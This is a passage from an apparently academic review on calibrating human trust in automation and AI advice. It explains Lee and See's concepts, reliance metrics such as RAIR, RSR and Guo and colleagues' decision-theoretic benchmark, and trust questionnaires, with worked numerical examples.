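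A 1998 experiment by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis fits this account. Participants whose automation was unreliable at first trusted it less and relied on it less even after it improved. Trust stayed higher when the automation started well and then got worse. Strong first impressions could produce the same result even if participants observed the automation just as much. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make some participants keep using the automation after their trust had fallen.

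Heavy reliance can also keep people from observing a system, even though relying on it gives them the chance to. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even if the automation sometimes fails. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had several other tasks to do were poor at detecting failures of highly reliable automation, and experienced pilots did no better. In 1996 they tested one remedy, giving the monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes during a simulated flight, and participants were then substantially better at detecting later failures.

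### How the outcome affects what people learn

In the equations so far, people respond only to how well the automation works. Yang and colleagues tested whether the consequences for the user also matter. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They first chose alone, then received a recommendation from an automated aid and made a final choice. After learning whether their final choice was right, they rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

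A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a right one raised it. A wrong recommendation lowered trust further if the final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised trust more if the person's first choice had been wrong. Yang and colleagues use the term "outcome bias", the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, for the effect of the final answer.

In their design, people chose between only two pictures, so a wrong recommendation led to a wrong final answer exactly when their final choice followed it. Trust may therefore have fallen further after these errors because the result was bad, or because people had relied on the aid when it failed. In either case, they had no more information about the aid's accuracy, since it made the same mistake whether or not they followed it. Reliance can thus affect trust even when everyone can observe the automation equally well.

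A later model by Guo and Yang, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe, accounts for the greater weight of failures. It predicts trust as a ÷ (a + b), where a is a running score for successes and b is one for failures. A person with scores of 8 and 2, for example, has a trust of 0.80. If a success adds 1 to a and a failure adds 2 to b, a success would raise that trust to 0.82, and a failure would lower it to 0.67. After much more experience, with scores of 80 and 20, a failure would lower it only to 0.78. On data from an earlier experiment, this model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation did. However, it assumes that the automation's ability never changes, so an experienced user in the model would be slow to notice a new fault or a repair.

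Prior knowledge can also reduce the effect of a failure on trust. In simulated motorway drives, trust in a highly automated car rose while the car drove without errors, fell after a malfunction or a request that the driver take over, and recovered with further faultless driving. But when drivers had learned in advance why malfunctions occur and had experienced how the car would respond, a malfunction no longer surprised them and their trust did not fall. Similarly, Riley found that people rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. An operator who knows that a controller fails during start-up can take over for those few minutes, then switch it back on and continue observing it.

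## Calibration, resolution and specificity of trust

An operator who knows that a controller fails during start-up, and trusts it less only then, has trust that matches the controller's capability. Lee and See think trust of this kind can reduce both misuse and disuse, and they describe the match between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Trust plotted against capability

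Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is low, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Lee and See show calibration and resolution in one diagram, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along a diagonal line. They label the area above the line as overtrust, leading to misuse, and the area below it as distrust, leading to disuse. To show resolution, they compare a range of capability with the corresponding range of trust. Resolution is good if the two ranges are equally long, and poor if a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range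 of trust.

A person's trust can have good resolution but poor calibration. If her trust is always ten points too low, plotting it against the system's performance gives a line parallel to the diagonal, because her trust still rises and falls exactly with performance. If a person's trust stays the same however the system performs, the line is flat. It crosses the diagonal at one point, where his trust is perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't respond to performance.

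Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high if trust reflects the capabilities of separate functions and modes, and low if it reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high if trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by a new situation, and low if it follows only long-term changes. If the officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their GPS receiver because of its past record, their trust had low temporal specificity, since it did not change when the receiver lost its antenna.

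High temporal specificity is hard to achieve because a single failure may be due to chance. Suppose an operator updates her trust as in Gao and Lee's equation, counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Her trust is 0.9, which matches the system's capability. If she gives each new outcome a weight of 0.5, one chance failure cuts her trust to 0.45. With a weight of 0.05, it falls only to 0.855, but if the system's capability really drops to 0.5, her trust will take about 14 outcomes, on average, to move halfway to the new level. An operator who sees only successes and failures therefore has to choose between overreacting to chance and reacting late to real changes. A display that shows why the system failed would let her avoid this choice.

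Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little. They suggest, as an idea to investigate, that people who are generally trusting may be better at adjusting their trust. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. This is the opposite of what one would expect if trusting people simply stopped checking.

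### Calibrated on average

Good calibration on average can be of little use without resolution. Suppose a system handles equal numbers of two types of case. It is right on 95 percent of type A and 55 percent of type B, so 75 percent overall. Without the system, the user is right on 80 percent of each type, and she knows this. She relies on the system wherever her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, and otherwise uses her own answer.

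| Trust in type A | Trust in type B | Where she relies | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | Nowhere | 80% |
| 78% | 72% | Nowhere | 80% |
| 95% | 55% | Type A only | 87.5% |
| 85% | 45% | Type A only | 87.5% |
| 90% | 85% | Everywhere | 75% |

In the first row her trust equals the system's average accuracy but has no resolution, and she gains nothing from a system that could have raised her score by 7.5 points. A manufacturer could easily produce such a user by publishing only a true figure for overall accuracy. In the second row she has noticed a difference between the types, but the difference she perceives is too small to change what she does.

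The fourth row describes someone whose trust in the system is ten points too low for both types. Her calibration is worse than in the first row, but she does as well as someone with perfectly calibrated trust, because her trust is still above her self-confidence of 80 percent for type A and below it for type B. An error in her trust lowers her performance only if it changes whether she trusts the system more than herself.

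This assumes that she can tell the types apart before she decides. If type A and type B look the same to her, she can't trust the system more on one than on the other, and doing everything herself is the best she can do. A cue that marks the harder cases would help her, but more experience with the system's average performance would not.

### Accurate trust with inaccurate self-confidence

Even perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a system is right on 80 percent of cases, all of one type, and a user trusts it to exactly that degree. Working alone, he is right on 70 percent but believes he is right on 90 percent, so he rejects the system and scores 70 percent instead of 80. A user with the opposite error, who is right on 90 percent but believes he is right on 70, would rely on the system and also lose ten points.

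Overtrust would help the first user. If an advertisement raised his trust to 95 percent, he would start relying on the system and his score would go up. Lee and See's diagram labels the diagonal as calibrated trust leading to appropriate use, which is true only if self-confidence is also accurate. In their text, they are more careful and write that inappropriate reliance depends only "in part" on how well trust matches capability.

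An experiment with 249 people suggests that such users are common enough to matter. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave participants multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they had got right. Those who overestimated their performance relied less on the system.

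However, the estimate covered the answers people gave after seeing the advice. Someone who rejected good advice got fewer answers right and so was more likely to count as overestimating. Part of the relation may therefore be an effect of reliance on overestimation.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that showed the right answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Reliance improved among those who had overestimated themselves, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves relied less appropriately afterwards and did worse. He and colleagues suggest that learning how good they were may have given these participants an illusion of being better than the AI. If so, correcting people's self-confidence without also telling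 them how good the system is can do harm.

### Scoring reliance directly

Because people with well-calibrated trust can still rely on a system poorly, many researchers measure reliance directly. The simplest way is to record how often people accept the system's correct outputs and how often they accept its incorrect ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice and found this approach in about half of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) mentions studies that report the two measures separately, add them, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions.

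Acceptance rates have a weakness, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe. A person who ends up with the same answer as the system may have relied on it, or may have had that answer already. They therefore ask people to answer first without advice, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. They define two measures:

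relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps a correct answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was incorrect

Suppose that someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it:

| Her first answer | System's answer | Cases | Final answers correct |
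| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

She accepts 68 of the system's 80 correct outputs, or 85 percent, which looks good. But she already had the right answer in 60 of those 68 cases, so her RAIR is only 8 ÷ 20, or 40 percent. She also accepts 13 of the 20 incorrect outputs, or 65 percent, but in ten of those 13 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the system did not mislead her. Her RSR is therefore a respectable 7 ÷ 10, or 70 percent.

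Schemmer and colleagues used these measures to test whether explanations help people use advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed data from 199. The AI system was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the experimenters chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only its verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it most. RAIR was 29.6 percent without explanations and 38.9 percent with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR hardly changed, at 71.9 and 69.5 percent. Trust in the system was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

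A higher RAIR is an improvement only if RSR does not fall. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed the important features, but they lowered RSR compared with no explanation. These results are consistent with examples making people more willing to accept any advice. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. People overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent of cases) as without (40.0 percent).

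Schemmer and colleagues call reliance optimal when both measures equal 1, but they expect nobody to reach this because some errors are random and give no sign that a person could detect. In one of their examples, the AI is right 99 percent of the time and the human 50 percent. If the AI's errors are random, the sensible policy is to accept all its advice, which gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. The person would then appear unable to resist bad advice, although no other policy would produce better results. They therefore judge reliance instead by whether the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

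### A benchmark for rational reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out correct, and point out that such scores can lead to contradictory conclusions. The 100 questions in the table illustrate this. The user scores 75, more than her 70 alone but less than the system's 80, so she should apparently have relied on it more. But she accepted 13 wrong outputs and rejected 12 right ones, so a researcher who counted errors would conclude that overreliance was the bigger problem.

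Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the system's answer, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the system when it disagrees with the person:

γ = P(final answer = system's answer | system's answer ≠ person's answer)

The appropriate level is the ideal decision-maker's γ. People who follow the system more often than this over-rely, and people who follow it less often under-rely. Since a wrong level may cost a lot or almost nothing, Guo and colleagues measure its cost with four scores:

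- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the better of the two sources, person or system.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- B is the score that the real person achieves.
- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the system as often as the real person does, but in the best-chosen cases.

The most that anyone can gain by combining the two sources is Δ = R − R₀. Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

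reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

In the earlier example with types A and B, suppose there are 100 cases of each type with yes-or-no answers, the type is the only clue to who is right, and within each type the user's errors are unrelated to the system's. The two disagree on 23 cases of type A, where the system is right 19 times, and on 47 cases of type B, where it is right only 11 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the system in all the type A disagreements and none of the type B ones, so the appropriate reliance level is 23 of the 70 disagreements, or 33 percent. R is 87.5 percent, R₀ is 80 percent and Δ is 7.5 points.

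| User | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the system on type A only | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Never follows the system | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always follows the system | 75% | 1.67 | 0 |
| Follows it in 23 of the 70 disagreements, at random | 78.4% | 0 | 1.22 |

The user in the last row relies on the system exactly as often as she should but does worse than if she had ignored it. Discrimination loss resembles poor resolution but is not quite the same. The user whose trust is 75 percent in everything has no resolution, but she never follows the system, so all of her loss counts as reliance loss. A trainer who responded by raising her trust in the whole system above 80 percent would lower her score from 80 to 75 percent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

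Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that the system's explanations had not improved results because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the system too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering people's trust across the board would have helped little.

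In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

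The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume that the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the outcomes in the data, which sets the benchmark too high and probably exaggerates discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it does not suit someone who estimates a price and settles on a figure between her own and the system's.

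### Whether trust and accuracy share a scale

The examples so far have compared trust with accuracy as if both were percentages. Accuracy is the proportion of cases a system gets right, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is not a proportion of anything, so it is unclear what it would mean for that rating to equal an accuracy of 75 percent.

The way questionnaire answers are converted to a 0-to-1 scale can determine whether people appear to trust a system too little or too much. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured people's trust in a skin-cancer detection system with a five-point questionnaire. To compare trust with the system's accuracy, they rescaled the answers so that the lowest possible answer became 0 and the highest became 1. The average was 0.73. Dividing the answers by five would have given about 0.78. For a system with an accuracy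 of 0.75, the first method would show slight distrust and the second slight overtrust.

One could instead ask people for a percentage, such as how often they expect the system to be right. The answers have the same scale as accuracy, but they express a belief, and Lee and See distinguish beliefs from trust. The difference may be small in practice. Ventura and colleagues also had people rate their trust in each prediction and estimate its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100, and the two correlated at 0.87. Perhaps people base their trust almost entirely on expected accuracy, or perhaps the participants did not understand that the questions were different.

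A researcher can instead ask only whether trust rises and falls with capability, without comparing levels. An operator whose rating drops from 6 to 3 when a controller develops a fault, and returns to 6 after the repair, is clearly responding to the controller, whatever a 6 means. This works for specificity and, more roughly, for resolution. The objection is more serious for calibration, which requires saying how much trust is enough. A researcher can sometimes avoid this problem by asking whether the person's level of trust leads to the right decisions, but that also depends on self-confidence, as in the case of the user who wrongly believed he was right 90 percent of the time.

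### Trust that matches by luck

Trust can also match capability by coincidence. Suppose a man trusts a navigation app at 80 percent because he likes its voice, and the app happens to be right 80 percent of the time. His trust is perfectly calibrated by Lee and See's definition. Alon Jacovi and three colleagues set a stricter condition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). As Benk and Sokol describe it, trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The usual test is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance changes too.

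The cause of trust matters for predicting whether a good match will last. A defender of the simpler definition could reply that the lucky man makes the same decisions as someone who has studied the app, and gets the same results. But that is true only until the app gets worse or he switches to another one with an equally pleasant voice.

But a causal link between a system's performance and a person's trust isn't enough for calibration. Someone might lower his trust after every error and raise it after every success, and still always trust the system too little. It seems best to use "calibration" for the match between trust and the system's capabilities, and to treat the cause of that match as a separate question. The usual test of calibration also needs care, because it often measures reliance instead of trust.

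### Telling people about a model's limitations

If trust ought to come from knowledge of a system, explaining the system's weaknesses should improve calibration. Ventura and colleagues tested this online with 418 people in the UK, in a sample stratified by age, sex and region. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI system's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the prediction. Participants estimated how well the system performed, and the most accurate tenth were offered a £1.50 bonus.

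Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw either two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Participants also received one of five sets of pictures, and the system's performance varied between sets.

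Trust in individual predictions averaged about 0.73 in the group that learned about the limitation and 0.67 in the group with no examples. The difference remained after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for people's general readiness to trust AI and similar factors. On the questionnaire about the system as a whole, an initial difference between these groups disappeared after the same adjustment. Ventura and colleagues describe the effect of disclosure on case-by-case calibration as reliable in the abstract but inconsistent in the discussion. The second description seems closer to the results, since the effect was significant in only three of six comparisons between trust in the predictions and measures of the system's performance.

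It is also doubtful that disclosing the limitation made the difference, because the group that learned about it had also seen two examples that the comparison group had not. The fairer comparison is with people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, and their trust did not differ significantly from that of the group that was warned. The result is therefore weak evidence that disclosing limitations improves calibration. If anything, people who received more information trusted the system slightly more, even when some of it was unfavourable.

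In Ventura and colleagues' study, the set of pictures people saw explained 30.6 percent of the variation in how far their trust in the predictions was from the system's measured performance, and the introductions added only 3.2 percent. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But the distance would vary between sets even if nobody had noticed this. If the system were right on 60 percent of one set and 75 percent of another, and everyone gave a trust rating of 70 percent, people would be ten points out on the first set and five on the second. The set explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people's trust had low resolution.

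In all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions the group saw. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match was due to chance, so the participants may simply have been lucky, like the man with the navigation app. They also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since participants could see how sure the system was but never learned which lesions were really melanomas.

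### Systems that respond to their users

Calibration treats capability as a property of the system that the user tries to estimate. Erin Chiou and John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, moved away from this view in *Trusting Automation* (2021). They argue that designers should support the process of trusting by making automation responsive to the people who work with it, rather than aim for maximum or calibrated trust. They had in mind more capable systems that work with people as partners and may have goals that conflict with theirs.

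A system might plan a factory's production, then revise the plan when an operator objects that it leaves no time for cleaning. The quality of the revised plan depends partly on her, so the system has no fixed capability for her to estimate beforehand. She instead needs to know whether it will take account of her objections.

This is a useful correction for such systems, but it doesn't remove the need for calibration. The operator still has to decide whether to accept the revised plan, and she can be wrong. A system could also gain her trust by accepting every objection, including mistaken ones. To tell whether its responsiveness justifies her trust, someone has to compare that trust with how well the plans work.

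### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol raise a more fundamental objection, that calibration requires a known right answer. They base it on a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where the possible outcomes are known or knowable, and large worlds, where they are not. In their view, calibration suits only small worlds.

They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. By the usual standard, his trust was appropriate because the tool was accurate. But he might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker. Asking whether he trusted the tool to the right degree leaves out those options.

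Lee and See's definitions explain part of this example. They define trust in terms of the person's goals, and the hiker presumably wanted to get home safely. The tool was good at finding short paths but had shown no ability to find safe ones, so he overtrusted it for his goal. With higher functional specificity, he would have trusted the distance it measured without treating that as advice about the storm.

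That reply works only if the goal is clear and someone can eventually judge whether the system served it. Benk and Sokol argue that people often form their preferences while making a decision, and that an AI system can change them. Suppose someone asks a language model whether to leave her job, and the conversation persuades her that free time matters more to her than money. The advice may then look good by a standard the model helped create. If she leaves, she will also never find out how her life would have gone if she had stayed.

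Guo and colleagues' benchmark does not solve this problem, because it needs a score for each outcome and an ideal decision-maker who knows the probabilities. Benk and Sokol reply that the framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. Raees and Papangelis note a related gap in the experiments they reviewed. Researchers have mostly studied classification, where each case has one right label, but generative AI output often has no single correct version.

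Benk and Sokol propose judging how people make a decision as well as how it turns out. An AI system could help people work out what they want, which options they have and whether to delegate the choice at all. Benk and Sokol admit this standard can seem strange, since most people would hesitate to call a hiker's decision successful if it led to a head injury, however carefully he had decided.

Many open-ended decisions contain smaller questions that have answers. The woman thinking of leaving her job can check the model's answers about her notice period and her pension. She can calibrate her trust in it on those points, as long as she does not take its accuracy about pensions as evidence that its advice about whether to leave is good.

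## How to measure beliefs, trust, intentions and reliance separately

Researchers have to measure someone's trust before they can compare it with what a system can do, but many measures of trust also pick up beliefs, plans or coincidence. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 separate questionnaires on trust in technology. The review also found that researchers most often used their own questions instead.

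### Beliefs

The most direct way to measure a belief about performance is to ask for a number. Participants in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) answered "Approximately, how accurate do you think the AI is?" A researcher can compare the answer with the system's record, but can't do this with a rating out of 7. Specifying the cases helps, for example by asking how many of the next 20 recommendations will be right, because otherwise one person may be thinking of easy cases and another of hard ones. A small bonus for accuracy, like the one Ventura and colleagues offered, gives people a reason to report what they expect rather than how much they like the system.

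People's estimates of a system's accuracy may still partly reflect how much they like it. In Ventura and colleagues' study, accuracy estimates closely followed trust ratings. Ratings on a third slider, for how trustworthy each prediction was, correlated at 0.91 with the accuracy estimates and 0.93 with the trust ratings. Ventura and colleagues merged trust and trustworthiness into one score, and suspect that people cannot reliably distinguish accuracy, trust and trustworthiness without guidance. But three similar sliders in a row also encourage similar answers. Asking people to estimate accuracy as a count of correct predictions, and to report trust by rating their agreement with statements, might separate the two better.

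An accuracy estimate leaves out process and purpose. In *Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation*, Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues took a first step towards a questionnaire that covers performance, process and purpose. They pooled 110 items, mostly from earlier questionnaires, and had 65 people online answer them about automation in general or about satellite navigation. They kept 59 items, which fell roughly into the three categories. However, 65 people is a very small sample for sorting 110 items, and the categories differ from Lee and See's. "Performance" here means that the automation would help a person do a job better, so an expert could give an accurate system a low score because she doesn't need it. "Purpose" includes initial faith in the automation, which is closer to trust than to a belief about what the designers intended.

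People may also not hold separate beliefs of each kind. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants rated an AI system's competence, integrity and benevolence. In a statistical model that treated the three as separate, integrity and benevolence had a correlation of 0.966, so the researchers combined those two and kept competence separate. To measure beliefs about process and purpose, researchers may do better to ask factual questions, such as which sensors a controller reads or whether its designers meant it for start-up. Ana, who left the controller off because of a fault that engineers had already repaired, would have given it a low rating on any scale, and only a question about its current faults would have shown why.

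### Trust

The most widely used questionnaire is the twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines and drew the items from those groups. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The researcher reverses the scores of the five negative statements, then averages all twelve scores. McGrath and colleagues later shortened the scale to a three-item version, the S-TIAS. Researchers also commonly use a questionnaire by Moritz Körber, often in adapted form. The Körber items below come from an adaptation in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026).

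| Item | Questionnaire | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The system is reliable" | Jian, S-TIAS | Belief about performance |
| "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" | Jian | Belief about purpose |
| "I am wary of the system" | Jian | Attitude |
| "I am confident in the system" | Jian, S-TIAS | Attitude |
| "I can trust the system" | Jian, S-TIAS | Attitude, or a belief that the system deserves trust |
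| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian | Experience |
| "I can easily predict the system's behavior based on my interactions" | Adapted Körber | Belief about performance |
| "I usually tend to trust automated systems" | Adapted Körber | General tendency to trust |
| "Overall, I feel comfortable trusting the automation in this software" | Adapted Körber | Attitude |
| "I am inclined to delegate decisions to this system when explanations are provided" | Adapted Körber | Intention |

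Sorted this way, seven of the twelve items in the Jian scale are about beliefs, four are about attitudes and one is about familiarity. None is about intentions. The scale therefore separates trust from the plan to rely fairly well, but not from beliefs. Ben, who knows that the controller is reliable but is uneasy about it, might score 6 on the belief items, 2 on the attitude items and 6 on familiarity after reverse-scoring, an average of 4.7. Someone with more even scores, 5 on the belief items, 4 on the attitude items and 5 on familiarity, gets the same average. Reporting the belief and attitude items separately would show the difference without collecting more data.

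The ten adapted Körber items are more mixed. Three are about beliefs, two about attitudes and two about intentions, including whether the person would recommend the system. The others cover familiarity, the general tendency to trust, and whether explanations help people decide when to trust. Three items mention explanations, so using the total score to test whether explanations increase trust would partly measure whether people like explanations. Zhou and colleagues' trust score also mixes beliefs and intentions.

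McGrath and colleagues tested whether scores on the Jian scale reflect differences in a system's trustworthiness. In their first study, 270 Americans each read a short description of a self-driving car, a medical app or a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, which had worked either well or badly in the past. Trust in the assistant averaged 5.03 when it had worked well and 3.38 when it had not, and the other two systems gave similar results. The second study, with another 270 people, varied the systems' integrity. The worse assistant, for example, had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without telling the user. Trust in it averaged 2.83, compared with 5.09 for the honest version.

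They then compared the S-TIAS with the full scale in a study of performance with 182 people and a study of integrity with 180. About half of each group answered each scale. The three S-TIAS items were highly consistent with one another, scoring 0.97 out of 1. The S-TIAS was also more sensitive to performance, with ratings of the good and bad assistants differing by 2.56 points, compared with 1.60 on the full scale. That makes it a good choice when a researcher needs to ask about trust several times and can accept a mixture of two attitude items and one belief item.

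Scores on both scales predicted people's stated intention to follow the system. In the first two studies, models that included trust explained at least 70 percent of the variance in intention. But the short scale's success was partly built in, because McGrath and colleagues chose the three items for the S-TIAS partly by how strongly each correlated with intention. "I can trust the system" correlated with intention at between 0.81 and 0.92, so high that the item barely separates trust from intention. Participants also answered the trust and intention questions one after the other. They had only read about the system, so the studies did not measure actual reliance.

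It is also unclear whether distrust is just low trust. McGrath and colleagues found that the negative items form a group of their own, as two earlier studies had. They and others read this as a sign that trust and distrust are separate. But the split might come from the wording, because every distrust item in the Jian scale is also negatively worded, and some people respond to negative statements differently whatever the topic.

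### Intentions

A measure of intention should be about a particular act. McGrath and colleagues used three statements, and the one closest to a plan was "I expect that I would follow the system's recommendation." Another statement, that the person would *like* to follow it, expresses a wish, which is closer to an attitude.

Questions about future use also measure intentions, though researchers sometimes count them as trust. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants rated how likely they were to use a technician or an AI assistant again, and the analysis treats these ratings as intentions, not trust. Willingness to use AI at some point is different from willingness to follow its next recommendation, and by Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, it should be the weaker predictor of whether someone follows that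 recommendation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither changed their choices when those choices carried incentives.

For an AI adviser, a better question might be, "In the next ten cases where the system disagrees with you, how many times do you expect to follow it?" The answer is in the same unit as the behaviour, so a researcher can compare the two directly. The researcher has to ask before the person sees the recommendation, because afterwards she would be reporting a decision she had already made. Her self-confidence and the stakes will also affect her answer, as they should affect any intention, but a wish to seem sensible may bias it. The answer can also be vague for a good reason, since someone who says "five" may be planning to judge each case on its merits.

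### Reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is whether a person switched the system on. This suits a pump controller, but people can leave on a system that gives advice and ignore what it recommends. Many studies of AI advice therefore use the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's.

Agreement can mislead because, as Schemmer and colleagues pointed out, people may already have had the system's answer. Suppose that people keep their first answer whenever the system gives the same one. Then:

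agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

The match rate is how often the person's first answer is already the same as the system's, and the switch rate is how often she changes to the system's answer when the two differ. Two users with 100 cases each might look like this:

| | Matches | Disagreements | Switches | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
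| First user | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Second user | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70% | 40% |

By agreement, the first user relies more. But the first user never once followed the system's advice, and the second did so 20 times.

The agreement rate can also change while the user's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a user answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, never changes an answer, and makes errors that are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the two agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of cases. If its accuracy drops to 60 percent, they agree on 54 percent. A researcher might conclude that the user had noticed the decline and started relying on the system less, when she had ignored the system throughout.

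Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Not All Trust is the Same*. In their study, 298 people used an AI system's help to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person completed 15 cases, and the system was wrong on four of them. About half gave an answer before seeing the system's prediction, and the rest saw it straight away. Overall, participants agreed with the system in 73 percent of cases, but those who answered first switched in only 35 percent of the cases where their first answer differed from the system's.

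Most of that agreement probably involved no reliance. People's first answers were right 67 percent of the time, so if their errors were unrelated to the system's, about 58 of every 100 first answers would have matched the system's prediction anyway. Switching in 35 percent of the other 42 cases would add about 15 matches, for a total of 73. The agreement and switch rates were related, with a correlation of 0.70, but one is a poor substitute for the other.

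The switch rate also has weaknesses. It uses only the disagreements, so someone with a match rate of 80 percent has only three usable cases out of 15, and her switch rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. People also sometimes change their minds without advice, and measuring how often requires a comparison group that gets a second try but no advice.

Another solution is to let people delegate a decision without seeing the system's answer, so that they cannot agree with it by coincidence. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants were more willing to delegate cases when the system displayed high confidence, even when its prediction was hidden. The paper calls this behaviour trust, although it is reliance in Lee and See's terms.

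For alarms, the equivalent of the switch rate is how often the operator complies when she would not otherwise have acted. If she had already smelled smoke, her response to the fire alarm shows little about her reliance on it. Researchers also need a separate record of what she does while the alarm is silent.

Checking is the hardest kind of reliance to record, and probably the one that studies most often leave out. Software can log whether someone opened the raw data and for how long, but many studies ask people instead. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on the use of generative AI, describes one that Hou and colleagues developed and tested on several large samples. It distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Such questionnaires record what people believe about their own behaviour, and someone who checks thoughtlessly may not know it. Logs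 are better evidence, though people also check because a rule requires it or because they are curious.

### Which questionnaire predicts reliance best

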